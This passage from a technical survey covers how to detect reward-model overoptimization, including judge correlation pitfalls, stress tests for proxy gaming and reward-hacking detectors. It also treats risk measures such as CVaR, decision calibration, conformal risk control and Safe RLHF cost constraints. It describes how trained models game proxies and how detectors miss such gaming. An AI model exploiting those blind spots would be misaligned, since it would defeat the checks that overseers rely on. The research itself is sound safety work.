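The 1% threshold sets the false alarm rate for the starting model's outputs, not for good outputs from the trained model. Training is supposed to change the model, so an excellent answer of a kind the starting model never wrote could also trigger the test. The compression can also cause misses. If annotators never noticed a harm, it didn't affect their preferences, and compression favors discarding it from the reward model, just as a value-equivalent world model can leave out the sleeping cat. GPT-4 checked for a list of familiar faults, so its labels are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

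Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty during training. In GPT-4's comparisons of responses from one model trained with each penalty, the distance penalty beat a KL penalty by 57% to 13% on helpfulness prompts, but only by 30% to 24% on harmlessness prompts. A developer who trains with the distance penalty should use another detector, because training reduces the distance directly, whether or not the responses improve.

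### A second judge

A developer can also keep one evaluator out of training and watch for the point where its scores fall while the proxy's keep rising. This detects faults in the proxy that the held-out evaluator doesn't share.

Quite different evaluators can share many faults. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On graded criteria, the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with people. The decision models tended to be less confident when they were wrong, so their uncertainty estimates helped find many of their mistakes. But passing the doubtful cases to a language model gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds, partly because the language models were mostly wrong on the same cases as one of the decision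 models.

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted scores over a large set of responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can mislead. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data, which many developers would accept. But picking the response GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have made over random choice. This method picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

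Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor responses from every model, and GPT-5 recognized this, but it doesn't help anyone choose between four responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The overall correlation combines the two:

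$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

The second part contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge that recognized difficult prompts equally well but chose between responses at random would still have a correlation of about 0.41.

Tied scores made it harder to choose between responses. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. In a test on 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare two responses directly raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. But that test included some very easy pairs, and direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget.

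Other judges showed the same gap on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Easy test cases can hide how poorly an evaluator handles harder ones. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt in the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four responses apart. Testing an overoptimization detector only on gibberish and endless repetition would inflate its score in the same way.

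Landesberg studied selection by a fixed judge rather than training, but the same reasoning applies to a detector that compares responses to the same prompts before and after training. Prompt difficulty cancels out of that comparison, so a judge's ability to recognize it is irrelevant. Unlike best-of-n, a detector can average over thousands of prompts, which can make a weak judge useful if its errors are random, but not if training increases the errors that favor the new responses.

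Landesberg also tested which uncertainty signals identify choices worth checking against the reference scores. A small gap between the top scores identified them poorly. The width of a confidence interval or disagreement between repeated judgements did better, but captured only 26% of the value of an ideal rule for deciding what to check.

### Changing the form and keeping the content

A more direct test is to change a feature that the language model may be exploiting, keep the content the same, and score the response again. Suppose the average proxy score rises from 6 to 9 during training, but drops to 6.5 when a developer rewrites the new responses as plain prose, without lists or padding. If the same rewriting leaves the old responses at 6, 2.5 points of the 3-point gain came from form. Unlike measuring disagreement between reward models, this test can reveal a fault that they all share,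 such as the bias toward lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

The developer has to know which features to change, so the test misses exploits that nobody thought of. The rewrite must also keep everything that matters. Removing the numbers from a summary changes its content, and a list of cooking steps may be easier to follow than a paragraph.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter and colleagues, 2026) develops tests of this kind. For reinforcement learning, it reports a precision of 78.4% (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of real cases the tests caught). An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gives the same two figures for a different method, a set of six detectors, so it is unclear how much of the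 performance comes from the stress tests.

Two of the six earlier detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which a developer usually can't see. The others look for signs such as unusual sequences of actions, impossible scores and tampering with the reward signal. Shihab and colleagues measured precision and recall on 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts. They chose the detectors' thresholds on the same episodes, using cross-validation to limit the bias.

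Precision also depends on how common reward hacking is. If it occurred in 20% of the labelled episodes, the two figures imply that the detectors gave a false alarm on about 5.6% of normal episodes. In a setting where only 1% of episodes involve reward hacking, the same detectors would have a precision of 13%, so about seven alarms in eight would be false. A developer therefore needs to know the false alarm rate on normal episodes as well as the precision.

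### A fair test

A fair test of a detector would use the outputs of optimized models and meet four conditions:

- It measures the signal at several strengths of optimization, from very little to well past the peak in true reward, and with more than one training method.
- It sets the alarm threshold on separate training runs.
- It uses people or programs that had no part in training the proxy or the detector to judge whether the outputs are harmful.
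- It includes runs in which the true reward never falls.

In a run that ends in overoptimization, the bad outputs come late, so anything that grows during training will seem to predict them, including the number of training steps. Testing a detector on runs that stay healthy is the only way to tell whether its signal responds to harm or just to time. A new detector should also beat a simple limit on steps or KL divergence.

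Counting correct alarms isn't enough either, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose training follows the curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. One detector always stops training too early, at $d = 1.5$, and loses 0.2 points compared with the peak. Another stops exactly at the peak in nine runs out of ten but misses it in the tenth, which continues to $d = 6$ and ends up worse than the starting model. That run loses 2.45 points, so the second detector loses 0.245 points on average, slightly more than the first, which never stops at the peak.

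None of the studies described here meets all four conditions. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues tested many strengths of optimization, but used a reward model in place of human judges. Miao and colleagues examined models trained with reinforcement learning, but relied on GPT-4 to identify hacked responses. Shihab and colleagues used expert labels, but for games and simulated robots. The largest language models trained in these studies had about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Large developers could run a better test by saving versions of a model throughout several training runs and paying people to compare their outputs.

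## Weighting uncertainty by possible harm

Most uncertainty estimates weight all errors equally, and the designer accounts for their consequences afterwards by choosing a threshold or penalty. Other methods include the consequences in the estimate, so that a small chance of serious harm can count for more than a large chance of trivial harm.

A large possible harm makes uncertainty decision-relevant only if the uncertainty affects how the available actions compare. Straub and colleagues describe choosing between three Swiss sites for underground nuclear waste storage, a decision that depends partly on the chance that erosion will expose the waste within a million years. An unknown factor may greatly change that chance without changing which site is best, while a factor with a smaller effect may change the choice.

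### Averages and tails

In his lecture notes, Simeone shows that the form of uncertainty an agent needs depends on its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral agent wants the best result on average, so it needs a probability for every state the world might be in. A risk-averse agent wants the best result it can count on with a chosen probability $1-\alpha$. For an action $a$, that result is the value at risk:

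$$V_\alpha(a) = \sup\big\{\nu : P\big(u(s,a) \ge \nu\big) \ge 1-\alpha\big\}$$

The delivery robot's careful rule suits this agent. It considers a set of likely states and picks the action with the best worst case among them. Simeone proves that, for the right set of states with total probability at least $1-\alpha$, this rule finds the action with the highest value at risk.

But the right set leaves out the worst states, up to a total probability of $\alpha$. The value at risk therefore limits how often things go badly, but not how badly they go. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) includes severity by averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

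$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(a) = \min_{q(s)\,\le\, p(s)/\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[u(s,a)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the agent's belief, and the minimum covers every distribution $q$ that makes no state more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as $p$ does. For the delivery robot, which puts the chance of thin ice at 2%, the measures at $\alpha = 5\%$ are:

| | Road | Pond (thin ice loses 100) | Pond (thin ice loses 10,000) |
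|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 7.8 | −190 |
| Value at risk | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR | 6 | −34 | −3,994 |

A robot using value at risk would cross the pond even if it would lose 10,000 points by falling through, but a risk-neutral robot would not. A robot using CVaR would take the road in both cases.

Variance is a poor substitute for CVaR because it also penalises good surprises. If the 2% chance were of gaining 120 points instead of losing 100, the variance would be the same, but the CVaR would be 10. Zou and colleagues penalise the spread of people's ratings, and they say this penalty is not equivalent to a tail measure such as CVaR.

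Tail measures depend on accurate probabilities for rare events. Suppose the robot knows only that 2% of 1,000 recorded crossings met thin ice. By a formula in Simeone's notes, the true chance could differ from 2% by up to 4.7 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If the robot allows for this error by planning for a 6.7% chance, the pond's average falls to 2.7 points, and even a risk-neutral robot takes the road. It would need about 8,200 recorded crossings, with thin ice still at 2%, before the pond had the higher average.

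### Approximating beliefs where mistakes are costly

An agent with exact probabilities can account for harm when it chooses an action. But large models have to approximate their beliefs, and *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) points out that standard approximations aren't guaranteed to be accurate in the regions critical for a decision.

Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, illustrate this with a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. The operator's belief has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near meltdown. One standard approximation fits a bell curve to the large peak and ignores the small one. Another accounts for both peaks but still underestimates the chance of a meltdown, so the operator keeps the plant running when they should shut it down.

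Loss-calibrated inference takes a probability model, some data and a loss $L(\theta,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $\theta$. Let $R_p(a)$ be the expected loss under the exact belief $p$, $a_p$ the action with the lowest expected loss, and $a_q$ the action that looks best under an approximation $q$. The method judges the approximation by

$$d_L(p\,\|\,q) = R_p(a_q) - R_p(a_p)$$

which is the extra loss from acting on $q$. In the power plant example, any approximation that leads the operator to shut the plant down has a score of zero, however poorly it fits the rest of the belief.

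Calculating this score requires the exact belief, so Lacoste-Julien and colleagues alternate between fitting $q$ and choosing an action. If $q$ can take any shape, no round increases the true expected loss. *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes* (2019) proves that the resulting decisions become optimal as data grow without limit, but data on rare harms are scarce.

The algorithm can also get stuck on a bad action, because it fits $q$ to the exact belief multiplied by $M - L(\theta,a)$, where $a$ is the current action and $M$ is a constant larger than any possible loss. This gives less weight to states where the current action does badly. Suppose the office assistant starts by planning to delete a folder that has a 2% chance of being the only copy. With $M = 1{,}001$, just above the largest loss, the chance falls to 0.002% in the approximation and the assistant keeps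 its plan. With $M = 10{,}000$, it falls only to 1.8%, and the assistant correctly switches to archiving. But as $M$ grows, the method approaches ordinary approximation, which ignores the loss.

The experiments don't strongly support the method either. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues generated 100 small classification problems and measured the extra loss on a scale from 0 (the best possible decisions) to 1 (the worst). When a miss was about five times as bad as a false alarm, loss calibration reduced the extra loss from 0.0099 to 0.0084. When a miss was 20 times as bad, it made almost no difference (0.1891 and 0.1890). Expectation propagation, a better general-purpose approximation that ignores the loss, had extra losses of 0.0011 and 0.0033 in the two cases. A designer should therefore try a better approximation before tailoring a poor one to the decision.

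### Calibrating predictions for decisions

People often have to act on predictions from a model that someone else trained. If the model is calibrated, its probabilities match how often events happen, so about 10% of the events it gives a 10% chance occur. When there are many possible outcomes, checking every combination of probabilities would take too much data. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, require only that people choosing between a limited number of actions can use the predictions to estimate their expected loss accurately.

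Their method takes a trained predictor $\hat p$, a set of labelled cases and the number of actions. The predictor is decision calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big]$$

for every loss $\ell$ with that number of actions and every rule $\delta$ that would be optimal for some such loss. Here $X$ is a case, $Y$ is its real outcome and $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the prediction. Someone who acts on the predictions then knows their average loss in advance, and can't reduce it by switching to a rule designed for a different loss.

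The usual test of confidence checks only how often the model's top answer is right, and it covers a much narrower set of decisions. Zhao and colleagues prove that this test is sufficient for someone who can either answer or say "I don't know", provided all wrong answers are equally bad. It is not sufficient for an assistant whose mistakes vary in harm, from using the wrong font to losing an archive.

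The algorithm corrects a predictor by grouping its predictions by the action they would lead to, finding the grouping with the largest average errors, shifting the predictions to remove those errors, and repeating. Zhao and colleagues tested it on images of skin lesions, using a model that was right about 90% of the time. In one example, a hospital had to decide whether to treat a patient, and the actual loss was usually much greater than the model's predictions implied. Recalibration made the actual and predicted losses nearly equal. In a wider test with three actions and random losses, it also improved the decisions slightly.

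In theory, decision calibration needs a manageable amount of data, but finding the worst division can take too much computation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. In practice, the algorithm uses an approximate search. The permitted error also grows with the largest possible loss. If deleting a folder could lose 1,000 points, a 1% tolerance allows an error of about 10 points.

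A bigger weakness for a safeguard is that the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests to delete folders and each time predicts a 0.3% chance that the folder is the only copy. As before, deleting is worth 10 points if another copy exists and −1,000 if not, and archiving is always worth 5.

| | Ordinary folders | Folders of departed employees | All folders |
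|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Only copies | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Predicted chance | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Actual frequency | 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Average if deleted | 9.0 | −192 | 7.0 |
| Average if archived | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated. It is also decision calibrated, because that condition covers only rules that depend on the prediction, and the prediction never changes. The assistant therefore deletes everything, including the only copies of 30 items. Archiving just the folders of departed employees would save 20 of those copies and raise the average from 7.0 to 8.9 points.

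Measuring calibration separately for the two groups would reveal the problem, unless the results are then averaged. Weighted by the number of requests, the average gap between predicted and actual frequency is 0.4 percentage points. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, requires accurate predictions within every group that an algorithm can identify from the inputs. It needs enough examples of each group, but a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about ten folders from departed employees, two of them the only copies of their contents.

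### Adjusting caution to measured harm

A designer can adjust the system's caution until it does little enough harm in test cases, instead of correcting the probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this with any model.

The designer needs $n$ labelled test cases, a setting $\lambda$ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and a loss that is never greater than $B$. Let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the test cases. To keep the expected loss within a limit $\alpha$, the designer uses the least cautious setting that satisfies the condition

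$$\hat\lambda = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\Big\}$$

The second term comes from assuming that the next case will cause the largest possible loss. With this setting, the expected loss on the next case is at most $\alpha$, even if the model's own probabilities are wrong. In a test on images of gut polyps, the designers allowed the system to miss 10% of each polyp's area on average, and it missed 9.87%.

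A guarantee against rare, severe harm takes a lot of data. Suppose the assistant deletes a folder only if its risk score is below a threshold, and deleting a folder that has no other copy loses 1,000 points. The designer wants to lose at most 1 point per request on average. With 4,999 test cases, the formula allows any threshold at which the assistant would have deleted no more than four such folders. With fewer than 999 cases, no threshold satisfies the formula, even one that caused no losses, so the assistant has to use its most cautious setting and delete nothing.

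The guarantee assumes that the next case is exchangeable with the test cases, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. Optimization breaks this assumption because it can make the errors that the risk score misses far more common than they were in the test cases. The guarantee is also another average, so with a limit of 4 points per request, the assistant in the calibration example could still delete all 10,000 folders.

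The formula also requires that more caution never increases the loss. This holds for the number of mistakes, but not for the share of actions that are mistakes. Suppose an assistant acts on ten requests and gets one wrong. If a stricter threshold blocks five of the correct actions, its error rate rises from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when caution can increase the loss, the formula can fail almost completely, with an expected loss close to $B$.

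One fix is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the system far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with adjusting only the average loss, which is less overcautious but whose guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that a guarantee is still possible if removing one test case hardly changes the chosen setting. For a system that acts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold,

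$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{system acts}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{2\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of cases by confidence when the designer removes one case. With 999 test cases, a target of 95% and an average $K$ of 5, the guarantee is about 94%. It is weaker if the system's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, because the threshold can then jump a long way.

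### Separate models of helpfulness and harm

An ordinary reward model combines helpfulness and harm in one score, so enough helpfulness can make up for any harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead have people judge which of two answers is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. They train a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model $C$ on the harm judgements.

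People also label each answer as safe or harmful. For a more harmful answer $y^+$ and a less harmful one $y^-$, the cost model minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y^+) - C(y^-)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s^+ C(y^+)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s^- C(y^-)\big)$$

where $s$ is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison, which leaves prompt offsets free. The other two fix them by pushing harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it.

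Dai and colleagues wanted to maximize the average reward $R$ while keeping the harm score $C$ of every answer at or below zero. That was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average harm score instead. They trained the language model to maximize $R - \lambda C$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ whenever the average harm score was too high. Three rounds of training made a 7-billion-parameter model both more helpful and less harmful, according to human judges.

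An average limit lets safe answers offset harmful ones. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within the limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method can give more weight to the highest costs, as CVaR does. The worst 1% of these answers has an average cost of 50, so a limit on that average would detect the harmful answer.

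Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add uncertainty to the constraint. During training, they limit the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then test the trained model on $m$ prompts that they kept out of training, and release it only if

$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m} \le \tau$$

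where $\bar C$ is the average cost, $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation across answers, $\tau$ the limit and $t$ a value from Student's t-distribution. Otherwise the procedure returns no model. If the average cost on the test is roughly Gaussian and the prompts in use resemble those in the test, the chance of releasing a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$.

In 30 trials of the procedure with $\delta = 10\%$, every model passed the test and none exceeded the limit, so the trials don't show that the test can reject a model that does. GPT-4 rated answers from a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way as less harmful than those from Safe RLHF in 46% of comparisons, and more harmful in 29%.

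This test measures only the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of prompts. It treats the cost model's scores as correct, so if the cost model gives the cheerful answer about medicines a low score, adding prompts makes the wrong result look more certain. An ensemble of cost models could reveal some of these errors, but not the ones its members share. The test can also miss rare disasters. With 4,000 prompts, it has only a 33% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers.

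Chittepu and colleagues also left out the two terms that set the cost model's zero point, so an average cost below zero no longer has a clear meaning. The procedure can still make a model less harmful by its own measure, but the statistical guarantee applies to a threshold that may not separate safe answers from harmful ones.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. This method also depends on how harm is defined in the cost model.

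### Harms that nobody listed

All these methods need someone to specify the harm first. In Safe RLHF, people label an answer as safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They also label a harmful answer as safe if its harm falls outside those categories, so the cost model learns to give it a low cost, which is worse than having no information about it.

Broad categories partly solve this problem, since "physical harm" covers bad advice about medicines without listing every drug. Chittepu and colleagues tested their model on eight categories, including crime, privacy and physical harm, and with GPT-4 as the judge, it beat the model they started from by 72% to 7%. But those tests covered familiar kinds of harm, and destroying a firm's only copy of a folder fits none of the eight categories. A better test would leave one category out of training and measure whether harm in that category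 still fell. Dai and colleagues had people attack their model after the first round and added prompts that exposed weaknesses missing from the original data. Developers can therefore extend such data, but only after someone has found the gap.

Designers can also use irreversibility as a stand-in for harm. An assistant that archives folders instead of deleting them will keep a folder that a court has ordered the firm to preserve, even if it has no information about the order. Checking irreversible actions is probably practical because few of the actions Anthropic analyzed appeared irreversible, but their rarity doesn't show how much unlisted harm the checks would prevent. The checks would also miss some reversible actions that are illegal, such as archiving a customer's data when the law requires the firm to erase it.

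The remaining option is to add a general penalty for harms that nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent shows that caution can protect against unlisted events in theory, but the robots in *UBP2* show how much it can reduce performance. The penalty also has to differ between actions, because subtracting the same number of points from all of them changes no decision.

The penalty can be limited to irreversible actions. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a folder is the only copy and, taking that risk into account, deleting it is worth about 9 points on average and archiving it 5. A 6-point penalty on deletion makes the assistant archive the folder, giving up about 4 points by the listed utilities. That is worthwhile if deleting such folders causes an unlisted loss of 1,000 points in more than 1 in 250 cases.
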